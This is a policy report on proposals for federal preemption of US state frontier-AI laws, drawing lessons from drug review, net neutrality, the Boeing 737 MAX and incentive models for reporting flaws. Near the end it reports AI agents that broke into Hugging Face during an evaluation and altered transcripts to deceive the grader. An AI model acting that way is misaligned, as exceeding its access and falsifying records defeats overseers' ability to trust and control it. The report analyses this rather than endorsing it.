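Congress can override, or preempt, state law by saying so in a statute. It has considered doing this for AI several times since 2025. The first proposal, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, was part of a budget bill until the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans had opposed the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. A later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

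The moratorium would have removed state laws and, in Bullock's words, replaced them with "essentially nothing", so the vote is poor evidence of how senators would respond to a bill that replaced state laws with federal safety rules.

The June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan offered such an exchange. For three years, it would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could have kept general laws and laws on what happens after a model's release. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". It also expected the draft to displace two California laws that are not mainly about catastrophic risk, one making developers publish summaries of their training data and, in part, another on watermarking AI content.

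Bullock expects that courts would have read the phrase even more broadly. No existing preemption law uses the words "specifically regulating", so judges would have looked at how courts treat similar phrases. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down another California ban on pork sales because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which a federal statute did not let states do. If judges applied the same reasoning to AI, they would strike down a state law framed as a rule about use if a company could comply only by training its model differently. This might have invalidated some state laws that protect children from harmful chatbots.

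Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He told Roll Call that the draft would make federal rules a limit on what states can require, instead of a minimum. Bullock worried less about losing existing state laws than about losing those that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when AI may be more dangerous. He would accept the loss of state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports in exchange for federal rules on the same subjects.

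### What section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would displace

Section 9 of the July bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes close to that trade. It bars states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States keep their general laws, their rules for people and companies that use AI, their protections for minors and their control over what their own agencies buy. State laws on training data or watermarks would mostly remain in force, unless they required disclosures about catastrophic risk. The bar has no expiry date, unlike the one in the June draft.

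The word "new" is ambiguous. California could argue that S.B. 53 is not new, because it took effect before the federal law. A developer could reply that "new" means additional to the federal duties, and that a ban on enforcing laws makes little sense if it spares every law already in force. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's summary of the bill supports the developer's reading, because it lists the three state laws as examples of the clause's targets. But judges give most weight to a statute's own words, so developers might spend years in court to find out which state laws they could ignore. One sentence in the bill naming the three laws would prevent this.

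If the clause does displace state framework rules, there might be a year when no American law requires the largest developers to have a framework. Section 9 has no delayed start, so if Trump signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California and New York would lose the power to enforce their rules that day. The federal duty to publish a framework would begin a year later.

The clause also covers more companies than the federal duties do, because it protects any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model. If a company trained a model as good at hacking as Mythos but stayed below the federal computing threshold, the federal duties would not apply, and no state could require a safety framework or an audit. The sponsors could fix this by limiting the clause to developers that the federal law covers.

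In other respects the federal bill is stricter than the state laws it would displace. Under S.B. 53, losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes injury or major property damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The federal bill would make any loss of control reportable. A company with $100 million in yearly revenue and very high research spending could also have to publish a framework under the federal bill but not under the state laws.

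Federal officials could probably run a better audit system than the states. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", but Bullock points out that its law gives no agency express power to define those standards, which leaves developers largely free to shop for a lenient evaluator. The federal bill's licensed verifiers would reduce that problem for the very largest developers.

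A state could still impose rules outside the three areas. For example, section 9 would not expressly prevent a state from requiring developers to install an emergency shutdown mechanism, because that rule would involve no disclosure, audit or incident report. A developer challenging the rule would have to argue that it conflicted with the federal law in some other way. The bill could therefore block a state from requiring a safety report but leave it free to attempt much more intrusive rules.

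### A stolen model under a ceiling and under a floor

Trahan's November outline would replace the ceiling in section 9 with a federal floor. State laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force, but the federal law would override weaker ones.

Suppose a state requires developers by law to report every serious incident to its emergency agency within 24 hours. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, a developer discovers that someone has copied its model's weights. Nobody appears to be in immediate danger. The federal deadline is 72 hours, so the company must report to the Commerce Department by 9 a.m. on Thursday.

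If the federal rule is a ceiling, the company has to meet only the Thursday deadline. The bill expressly bars states from imposing new reporting duties for certain incidents, including the theft of model weights. If the state sued, the company would ask the court to dismiss the case because federal law displaces the state's 24-hour rule. The state might still learn of the theft, since its attorney general could have opted in to receive the federal report, but that report might arrive two days later than the state wanted.

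If the federal rule is a floor, the state's deadline stands because it is more protective. The company must report to the state by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and to the Commerce Department by Thursday. It would probably send both reports on Tuesday and correct them as it learned more. That is inconvenient, but the company can obey both laws. The strictest state would in effect set the national deadline.

A state law would be harder to judge if it gave companies seven days to report a theft, rather than the federal bill's three, but also required them to report serious jailbreaks, which the federal bill does not. A court could compare the two laws as a whole or one provision at a time. Under the second approach, a company would have three days to report a theft under federal law and seven to report a jailbreak under state law. The outline leaves unclear who would decide what counts as "more protective",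 or how.

A federal floor gives developers little relief because it displaces only weaker state rules, which a company that follows the federal rule will often satisfy already. A federal ceiling gives developers one set of rules in the areas it covers, but if those rules prove too weak, states must wait for Congress to change them.

### The case for one rulebook

CCIA wants a national standard but does not insist on preemption. Schruers said at a panel on 1 December, "The real question is do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" He worries that inconsistent rules fall hardest on small businesses, some of which might withdraw from states with demanding rules. That is a fair objection to many AI laws, but it applies much less to the three frontier laws, whose main duties fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue.

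In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue. Wagener expects preemption to speed up AI adoption, which would raise productivity and therefore tax revenue. If preemption did little to speed up adoption, about 94% of the saving would disappear.

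The figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and no independent body has produced it. It also covers state AI laws as a whole, and he published it before the New York and Illinois frontier laws took their present form. Requiring a handful of developers to publish safety plans seems unlikely to discourage a hospital or bank from using AI. The estimated federal budget savings also leave out any harm that state laws prevent.

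OpenAI has proposed creating uniform rules without waiting for Congress, an approach Lehane calls "reverse federalism." States would pass laws that closely match one another until they amount to a national standard. He wants states to agree on published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and to leave national security and highly technical reviews to federal experts. Congress could then adopt the same rules more easily, because large states would already have them.

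New York rewrote its law to follow California's, which is good evidence that states can align their laws themselves. But nothing requires them to stay aligned. New York set a 72-hour deadline where California allows 15 days, and Illinois added a compulsory audit. OpenAI itself has since supported additions to California's law. If California adopts them and the other two states do not, the laws will differ more. States can copy a change quickly, but developers cannot know in advance which states will.

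### The case for letting states go further

Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, says the President "does not have the authority" to eliminate state laws, but he accepts that Congress does. He would like Congress to pass a national law that matches the strongest state protections, and to leave direct contradictions to the ordinary rules on conflicts between state and federal law. Such a law might give companies much of the uniformity they want, since states would have less reason to add their own rules. A weak federal law would give states more reason to add them, and they could do so if it set only minimum standards.

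Fiefia's opposition shows that the dispute does not simply follow party lines. He was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter in June against the three-year bar, warning that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" it in court. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at the December panel. That objection applies more strongly to the introduced version of the FRONTIER Act, because its bar would last until Congress repealed it.

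He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. Section 9 follows that division fairly closely. It would let Utah require the child protection plans for chatbots in his bill, but probably not the bill's catastrophic-risk plans and incident reports. His bill therefore regulated risks that he now assigns to the federal government. He defends state action on the ground that Congress has not acted, and the two positions are consistent as long as that remains true.

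Fiefia and Butler doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers expected some federal action but was unsure how comprehensive it would be. New York's law and most of Illinois's will take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress begins.

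## What do other industries show about which rules last?

Statutes usually outlast executive decisions, but a statute alone does not make a rule last. Drug companies have planned around the same system of fees and review deadlines since 1992. But internet providers worked under a single statute for years while regulators imposed, repealed and restored the same duties, and Congress let two security programmes expire by not renewing them in time. A settled process can also fail, as it did when regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX with a fatal design flaw.

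### Why people may not believe a well-meaning government

The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government can end up worse off by choosing the best policy at each moment than by committing to a rule in advance, because people act on what they expect it to do later. This can happen even if the government is well informed and wants exactly what its citizens want, and even though it remains free to do what the rule would have required.

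One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, because levees would cost too much, and the government announces that it will not build any. Once families have moved in, though, protecting them is the right decision. The families can foresee this, so they build their houses and the government builds the levees. Governments face a similar temptation with patents. Once an invention exists, cancelling its patent would let everyone use it cheaply, but inventors who expected that would not have done the work.

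In the mathematical version, people make a decision x₁ and the government then sets a policy π₂. A government that waits to choose π₂ treats x₁ as fixed, while one that commits in advance also considers how π₂ will change x₁ and how much that change matters to society. They choose the same policy only if people ignore future policy when making their decisions or if changes in those decisions don't matter to society.

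Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written when the two won the Nobel prize in economics, sets out their best-known case, inflation. A central bank can briefly reduce unemployment by causing more inflation than people expect. People learn to expect it, so unemployment returns to its normal rate, u*, and the inflation remains. In the simplest model, inflation settles at

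π = α(1 − k)u* / γ

Here α is how strongly surprise inflation reduces unemployment, k is the fraction of normal unemployment that the bank aims for, and γ is how much it dislikes inflation. If normal unemployment is 5%, k is 0.6, α is 1 and γ is 0.5, the country gets 4% inflation and still has 5% unemployment. If the bank could bind itself to zero inflation, unemployment would still be 5%.

The same problem could undermine a promise that no developer will receive an export control letter for a jailbreak it reports itself. After a developer reports a serious flaw, officials may believe that restricting the model is best for the country. Developers can foresee this, so the promise might not persuade them to report more. Officials could then know less about flaws than if they had been unable to break the promise, even if they had a good reason each time they broke it.

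Kydland and Prescott relied mainly on theory and simulation. In one simulation, a government kept adjusting a tax credit for business investment as companies reacted to the last change. The economy did better for two rounds, then worse, and ended up well behind an economy where the government left the credit alone. In another simulation, the swings grew with each round. They admitted that their models were far from a tested theory. Better evidence came later, when New Zealand, Sweden, Britain and other countries made their central banks more independent. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says such reforms were "arguably" an important reason for the low inflation that followed, and cites studies in which independence reduced inflation without raising average unemployment.

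The two economists wanted simple rules, so that everyone could see when a government broke them, and a slow procedure for changing them except in emergencies. Congress could, for example, pass rules on taxes and money that took effect only after two years. That delay would be too long for AI. GPT-5.6 reportedly matched Mythos at hacking within about three months, so a rule written around Mythos would have been out of date long before it took effect. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences raises the same objection for economic policy, saying that simple rules make it hard to respond to the unexpected and that a government may do better with discretion than with a bad rule.

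Independent central banks are a compromise in which elected politicians set the goal and the bank decides how to meet it. Congress could do the same with an AI agency by setting its purpose and deadlines in a statute and letting it choose the tests. A government can also earn trust without a new law by keeping its promises for long enough, though the developers restricted in June 2026 have had little time so far to see it do so.

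### What telephone companies feared

In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994), Levy and Spiller compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They concluded that companies will not make long-term investments unless something restrains officials from acting arbitrarily. Many kinds of regulation worked well enough once that restraint existed.

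A telephone company cannot take its cables elsewhere, so once it has buried them, the government can force its prices down until they barely cover running costs. Spiller and Tommasi explain in *The Institutions of Regulation* (2004) that the company will keep operating, because some income is better than none, but it will not lay more cable. Voters get cheap calls for a while, and the government never has to seize anything. Spiller and Tommasi give the example of Azurix, which paid almost $440 million in 1999 to run water services in the Argentine province of Buenos Aires. Within about two years it decided to leave, accusing the province of breaking written commitments.

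Countries restrain their officials in different ways. American companies can challenge a regulator's decision in court. British governments control Parliament and can easily change the law, so Britain put its telecommunications rules into licences that courts treat much like contracts. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, report that investment jumped, although Britain had little experience of regulating private utilities.

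Jamaica went further in 1988, giving one company a monopoly for 25 years and guaranteeing it an after-tax return of 17.5% to 20% on its shareholders' money. Spiller and Sampson, in *Regulation, institutions and commitment*, found that service improved greatly and defended the arrangement as a second-best answer to the country's weak institutions. But Spiller, in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*, had warned in 1992 that such generous terms might tempt a later government to renegotiate.

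*Globalisation and Regulatory Autonomy in Small Developing States* (Lodge and Stirton, 2002) describes how the deal ended. Internet calls let customers bypass the company's international lines. The American regulator cut the rate US carriers paid to connect calls to Jamaica from 57.5 cents a minute to 19 cents, which reduced the profits that had funded the domestic network. A new minister licensed rivals. In 1999 the company agreed to give up its monopoly in stages, 14 years early. Its licence had lasted through a change of government, but neither side had planned for the new technology.

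Five countries are too few to prove a general law, and countries with erratic officials often have other problems that deter investors. Spiller also limits the argument to utilities. He thinks most other industries do not need such strong safeguards, because their assets have other uses or they sell abroad.

AI developers fall somewhere in between. A company can rent out a data centre or resell its chips, but it cannot recover what it spent training a model that officials then keep off the market. Foreign sales offer some protection, unless officials restrict those sales specifically, as they did with Anthropic. The theory therefore gives more reason to worry about spending on a specific model, including spending to make it safe, than about investment in AI as a whole.

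### Drug review: deadlines with money behind them

Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new medicine if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object in time. Congress began requiring the agency's approval in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad. The FDA then had 180 days to decide, but it routinely missed this deadline because it had too few reviewers. By the late 1980s, approval usually took more than two years.

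The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made drug companies pay for faster decisions on their applications. The fee for a full application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to more than $4 million by 2025. In return, the FDA agreed that by 1997 it would act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of urgent ones within six. The FDA could collect the fees only if Congress kept up the agency's ordinary budget, so Congress could not replace public money with the companies' money.

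The Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Applications also improved in those years, so the fees that funded extra reviewers may not explain all of the change. But the law had already required the FDA to decide faster for 30 years, and it had not done so, which suggests that the extra reviewers mattered more than the deadline alone.

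The FDA negotiates its review goals with the industry every five years and sends them to Congress in a letter; they are not in the statute. Nothing happens automatically if the agency misses one. In April 2025 it missed its date for Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine, reportedly after a political appointee intervened, and approved the vaccine about six weeks later for a narrower group of people.

The fee programme also has an expiry date, currently September 2027. Congress has always renewed it, because a long lapse would force the agency to lay off reviewers, and companies and patients would object.

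The safety dispute is about whether deadlines make reviewers rush. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn or to need severe warnings. FDA staff challenged the data, and the researchers corrected some errors but kept their conclusion. The difference is small over longer periods. The Government Accountability Office found that safety problems had led companies to withdraw 3.1% of the new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000.

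The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to medicines had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that withdrawn drugs had led to the loss of at most 56,000. Deadlines may well have made some decisions worse, but faster review appears to have done more good than harm.

An AI law could copy the FDA's link between fees, staff and deadlines. The FRONTIER Act's registration fees would not create that link. The FDA's timetable would be harder to copy. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, while a developer may change its model every few weeks, and a ten-month review could outlast the model's time on the market. The FDA also has decades of experience with clinical trials, so a company knows roughly what evidence it needs. Nobody yet has an equivalent method for showing that a frontier model is safe, and more money would produce one only gradually.

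### Net neutrality: one statute, opposite rules

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should not block, slow or favour particular websites. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 allows strict regulation of a "telecommunications service" but much less of an "information service", and Congress did not make clear which of these home broadband is. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has answered the question both ways:

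- In 2002, it classified cable broadband as an information service. The Supreme Court accepted this in 2005.
- In 2015, a Democratic majority reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service and imposed net neutrality rules. An appeals court upheld them in 2016.
- In 2017, a Republican majority reversed the classification and repealed the rules. The same court accepted most of the repeal in 2019.
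- In April 2024, a Democratic majority restored the rules, but a court suspended them before they took effect.
- On 2 January 2025, a federal appeals court in Ohio held that broadband is an information service and struck the rules down.

Under Chevron deference, judges could uphold opposite net neutrality rules under the same statute. The Ohio court ruled after *Loper Bright* ended that deference, so it decided for itself what the statute meant. Supporters of the rules chose not to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, and a future FCC will find it very hard to bring them back without a new law from Congress. The question is now fairly settled in favour of having no federal rule, though California still enforces its own.

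The commission's formal independence did not keep its policy stable. The President's party normally holds three of the five seats, and the commissioners voted 3–2 along party lines in 2015, 2017 and 2024. An independent AI agency with the same design could change its policy just as often.

Internet providers coped with the reversals fairly easily because most were not blocking websites anyway. Similar reversals would disrupt AI developers much more if the disputed term determined whether they could release a model. Developers also could not wait for the courts to settle its meaning, since more than 20 years passed between the FCC's first classification and the ruling in Ohio, and several generations of models can appear in two years. If Congress wants the FRONTIER Act to be predictable, it would do better to define "loss of control" in the text than to leave the phrase to successive administrations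 and then judges.

### Chemical plants and cyber threats: the missed renewals

In 2006, Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security power to set security standards for chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. About 3,200 high-risk plants needed approved security plans, and federal inspectors checked them. The department published a list of chemicals and quantities that a plant had to report, so companies could tell whether the law applied to them.

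The power expired on 28 July 2023. Three days earlier, the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a quick vote in the Senate. The programme no longer required plants to follow their plans, and inspectors could visit only by invitation. By the end of 2025, Congress had still not restored the power.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they told one another, or the government, about cyberattacks. It expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Paul, who by then chaired the responsible Senate committee, had opposed a simple renewal. Congress restored the law on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It then extended the law to 30 September 2026, so companies that had relied on it for a decade had to check every few months whether it was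 still in force.

Both laws were clear, and neither lapse happened because Congress had judged the law a failure. The programmes would end if Congress did nothing, so one senator could cause great delay. The drug fees also have an expiry date, but if they lapsed, the FDA would quickly lose its reviewers and companies would lose their launch dates. When the chemical programme lapsed, the plants saved money, and the public would notice the lapse only after an attack. AI safety duties would be more like the chemical programme, because developers would lose little on the day a duty expired.

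Even so, the chemical programme lasted more than 16 years, while Biden's executive order on AI lasted about 15 months. Expiry dates are also useful in a field that changes so fast, because they make Congress revisit old thresholds. Congress could get much of that benefit with less risk by requiring a review every two or three years and keeping the duties in force until it votes to change them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: predictable and unsafe

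The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Amodei's model for AI regulation, works under a long-established statute and has detailed published standards and permanent staff. Few AI developers could set a launch date six years ahead, as Boeing did in 2011 when it announced that airlines would receive the 737 MAX from 2017. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017, and Boeing delivered the first one that May.

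One of the new planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the change, and the pilots' manual did not mention MCAS.

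The process had two weaknesses that an AI law could repeat. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its checking, because they know the aircraft best and the agency lacks the staff. It delegated most of the certification work on the MAX to Boeing employees. It also treated the MAX as a new version of a plane it had first certified in 1967, so Boeing did not have to meet every modern standard. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to keep the differences small, since airlines did not want to pay for new pilot training.

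After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency left the planes in service while Boeing worked on one. China grounded them the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. The planes did not carry American passengers again until the end of 2020.

The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would be more independent than Boeing's employees were, but a developer would still choose its own verifier. A company would also have reason to describe a much more capable model as a small update, as Boeing did with its plane. The bill leaves officials to define what counts as a substantial change, and their definition would matter more for AI than for aircraft because AI developers release new versions several times a year, while Boeing does so about once a decade.

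Congress tightened the certification law in December 2020. It made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. It also barred the agency from certifying any airliner after 27 December 2022 that lacked a modern system for alerting the crew. Boeing had not finished two other versions of the MAX by then. Days before the deadline, Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements.

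## How does unequal treatment affect safety work and competition?

Unequal treatment can leave a developer better off hiding a flaw in its model than reporting it. It can also lead customers to leave a company that officials have restricted for one that officials have not. A common rule would reduce both problems, but it would probably suit the largest developers best, since they already employ the lawyers and testers it would require. The argument about safety is mostly theoretical so far, and no public evidence shows that the government's actions in June 2026 led any developer to hide a flaw.

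### When it pays to report a flaw

Boeing had commercial reasons to play down the differences between the 737 MAX and its older planes. An AI developer that finds a way around its own model's safeguards may have similar reasons to keep quiet. Whether it gains by telling the government depends on four quantities:

- p is the chance that a report leads officials to suspend the model.
- L is the developer's loss from a suspension.
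- q is the chance that an unreported flaw comes out anyway and leads to a suspension.
- P is the extra penalty for having kept silent, such as a fine.

On average, reporting the flaw costs the developer pL, and staying silent costs q(L + P). A company that considered only these costs would report the flaw if pL were less than q(L + P). The numbers below are illustrative, with L and P both set at 100.

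| Situation | p | q | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No published standard | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50 | 40 | Silence |
| Published severity scale, minor flaw, leniency only for companies that report | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 40 | Reporting |
| Published severity scale, minor flaw, leniency for everyone | 0.1 | 0.04 | 10 | 8 | Silence |
| Published severity scale, serious flaw | 0.9 | 0.2 | 90 | 40 | Silence |
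| The same serious flaw, with good audits | 0.9 | 0.5 | 90 | 100 | Reporting |

A severity scale helps because a developer with a minor flaw no longer has to fear that officials will treat it as a disaster. But if officials are just as lenient about minor flaws they discover themselves, the developer also risks less by staying silent and still has no reason to report. Officials therefore need to reserve this leniency for developers that report their flaws.

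A clear scale can also discourage developers from reporting serious flaws. A developer has more reason to stay silent if it knows that a report will almost certainly get its model taken off the market than if it can hope for leniency. For these flaws, the government has to raise either the chance of discovery or the penalty for staying silent.

Companies also care about things the formula leaves out, such as their reputation and the harm a flaw could do. Mark Zuckerberg relies on market incentives, and in September he gave the example of AI agents that ignore their users' instructions, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *回应安全担忧 AI巨头推动设立自律监管机构*. Market incentives work well for that problem but less well for a jailbreak, because the customer who uses one wants the model to misbehave.

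### Who else might find the flaw

Audits increase q, the chance that a hidden flaw comes out. With no severity scale, reporting costs less than silence in the example once q passes 0.25. An audit that raised q from 0.2 to 0.4 would double the cost of silence to 80. Audits have this effect only if auditors look in the right places and are willing to report what they find, which is harder when the developer pays them and can replace them.

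In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei proposed that evaluators work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). They would probably notice more than an auditor who visits twice a year. But Conrad Stosz, a former government evaluator, questioned how they would stay independent, according to Voice of Sikkim's account of an Associated Press story. Evaluators who share an office with the engineers they check may become reluctant to get them into trouble.

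Employees often know about a flaw before anyone else. Bullock criticises the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan because it would protect employees from retaliation only if they reported a violation of federal law. An engineer who warned officials about a dangerous but lawful model could still be fired. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also cover warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security. Trahan's office told Bullock it might close the gap.

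Business partners can report flaws too. In June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials that Amazon's researchers had got Anthropic's Fable 5 to produce information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department sent its directive three days after the model's release. International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

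Amazon's motives are hard to judge because it competes with Anthropic but also stood to lose from a suspension, having committed $13 billion to the company and pledged up to $20 billion more. A published severity scale would make its motives matter less, because officials could measure the flaw regardless of who reported it. Without one, a company might get a rival's model suspended by describing a small flaw in alarming terms.

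In June, the two sides disagreed more about how serious the jailbreak was than about secrecy. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or remove the model and that "Dario refused". Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that no model can resist every jailbreak. A duty to report would not have resolved the dispute, since officials already knew about the flaw.

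A developer that has seen a model taken off the market because of a partner's phone call may give fewer partners early access, and would then learn about fewer flaws before launch. Software companies have reduced a similar problem through coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker first and allows a fixed period for repairs, often 90 days, before making the flaw public. A law on frontier models could set a much shorter period and let the finder go straight to the government in an emergency.

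### The value of good relations

When officials have no published standard, the chance that they suspend a model may depend partly on how much they like the company. Suppose a new model has a 40% chance of containing a jailbreak that officials hear about, and they would suspend the model in half of those cases. If a suspension costs the company 100, its expected loss is 20. A testing programme that halves the chance of a jailbreak would save it 10, and so would a lobbying campaign that halves the chance of a suspension after one. If lobbying is cheaper, the company has reason to choose it over testing, even though lobbying doesn't make the model safer.

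Axios concluded in July that AI companies "need to keep the government happy" after what happened to Fable. That can involve real safety work. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, which may have made its models safer. But companies can also please officials by donating to their causes, praising their policies or dropping a lawsuit. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon when it lost its models, so other developers might reasonably avoid public disputes with the government, even if the two events were unrelated. That would harm safety if the dispute they avoided was over a dangerous use of AI.

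### Racing to the precipice

Unequal treatment can also affect how careful rival developers are. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

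A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. Enmity ranges from e = 0, where the team does not mind which of them wins safely, to e = 1, where a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

If two teams know each other's ability and the leader, ahead by Δ, chooses safety s, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. It would then score less than s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. It has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or 1 if its lead is bigger than e.

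With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. Government restrictions change the result by changing the lead:

- If officials delay only the leader and its lead falls to 0.15, its safety level drops to 0.25.
- If they delay only the follower and the lead grows to 0.45, the safety level rises to 0.75.
- If they delay both teams equally, the lead and the safety level stay the same.
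- If they require both teams to have a safety level of at least 0.6, even a leader with a lead of 0.15 can choose 0.75 and still win.

In this model, restricting one company could make everyone less safe if that company is ahead. The common minimum is the most reliable of the four policies because it works regardless of which company is ahead.

Armstrong and his colleagues also found in their model that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's abilities, which is a reason to be wary of common tests. A company could learn from a public benchmark ranking every frontier model that it was only slightly behind and might win by cutting corners. Officials could reduce this effect by publishing whether a model met the safety standard, but not its capability score.

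The assumptions are extreme: one team wins everything, safety work always slows a team down, and no customer or regulator penalises carelessness. In practice, some safety work helps a developer sell its model. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues, against a common assumption, that a race between countries is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back than race if it believes the other will hold back too. If developers are in a similar position, much of the benefit of rules that apply to everyone could come from reassuring each company that its rivals will also hold back.

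Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's models were under export controls for 18 days, a fifth of a three-month lead. The controls did not stop Anthropic's research, so the setback was probably smaller. But they barred its foreign employees from using its best models, and Anthropic relies on its models for much of its programming.

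### The case for leaving officials some discretion

An unclear rule can make companies more careful. A driver who knows that the police stop cars only above 80 miles an hour may drive at 79, while one who doesn't know the threshold may drive slower. Altman seemed to draw a similar lesson from Anthropic's experience. "You really want to be confident in your safety claims," he said on CNBC in July, because otherwise the world would get uncomfortable very fast.

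The threat of suspension gives a company a reason to be careful only if being careful makes suspension less likely. Suppose officials suspend careless companies half the time and careful ones 40% of the time, and a suspension costs a company 100. Being careful then saves the company 10 on average. If a clear rule reduced the risk for careful companies to 10%, being careful would save 40. A safety programme that cost 20 would therefore be worth paying for only under the clear rule. If developers believe that politics or luck decides who gets suspended, they will all fear suspension, but that fear won't make any of them much safer.

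A better argument for discretion is that companies can game a fixed test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. American regulators exposed this in 2015.

A model may cheat on a test even if its developer does not. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, then altered transcripts of their actions to deceive the automated grader, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. A regulator that relied on one fixed, automated test could be fooled in the same way.

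Examiners deal with this problem by publishing the syllabus and keeping the questions secret. The government could similarly publish the kinds of danger it tests for, how it grades their severity and what follows from each grade, while changing the actual tests often. Developers would still be unsure how their model would perform, but not how officials would respond to the result. Officials would still need some discretion to deal with dangers missing from the published list.

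### What developers did after June 2026

No company has publicly said that it reported more or fewer flaws because of the export controls or the delay to GPT-5.6. A chilling effect on reporting would be hard to detect without confidential records of the flaws developers found and what they did about each one.

OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of government pressure changing a release decision, but it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI became more open about flaws.

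Anthropic has since slowed down without a public order. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027. Mynavi News reports that the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It would delay again if it was not satisfied by January. It is also testing a 14-day wait before a newly trained frontier model can help develop the next generation.

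Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused the delay. It adds that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. Amodei did not attribute either decision to the government's treatment of the company. Fear of another directive could have influenced Anthropic, since misuse was the official concern in June, but this is speculation. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after incidents with its own agents.

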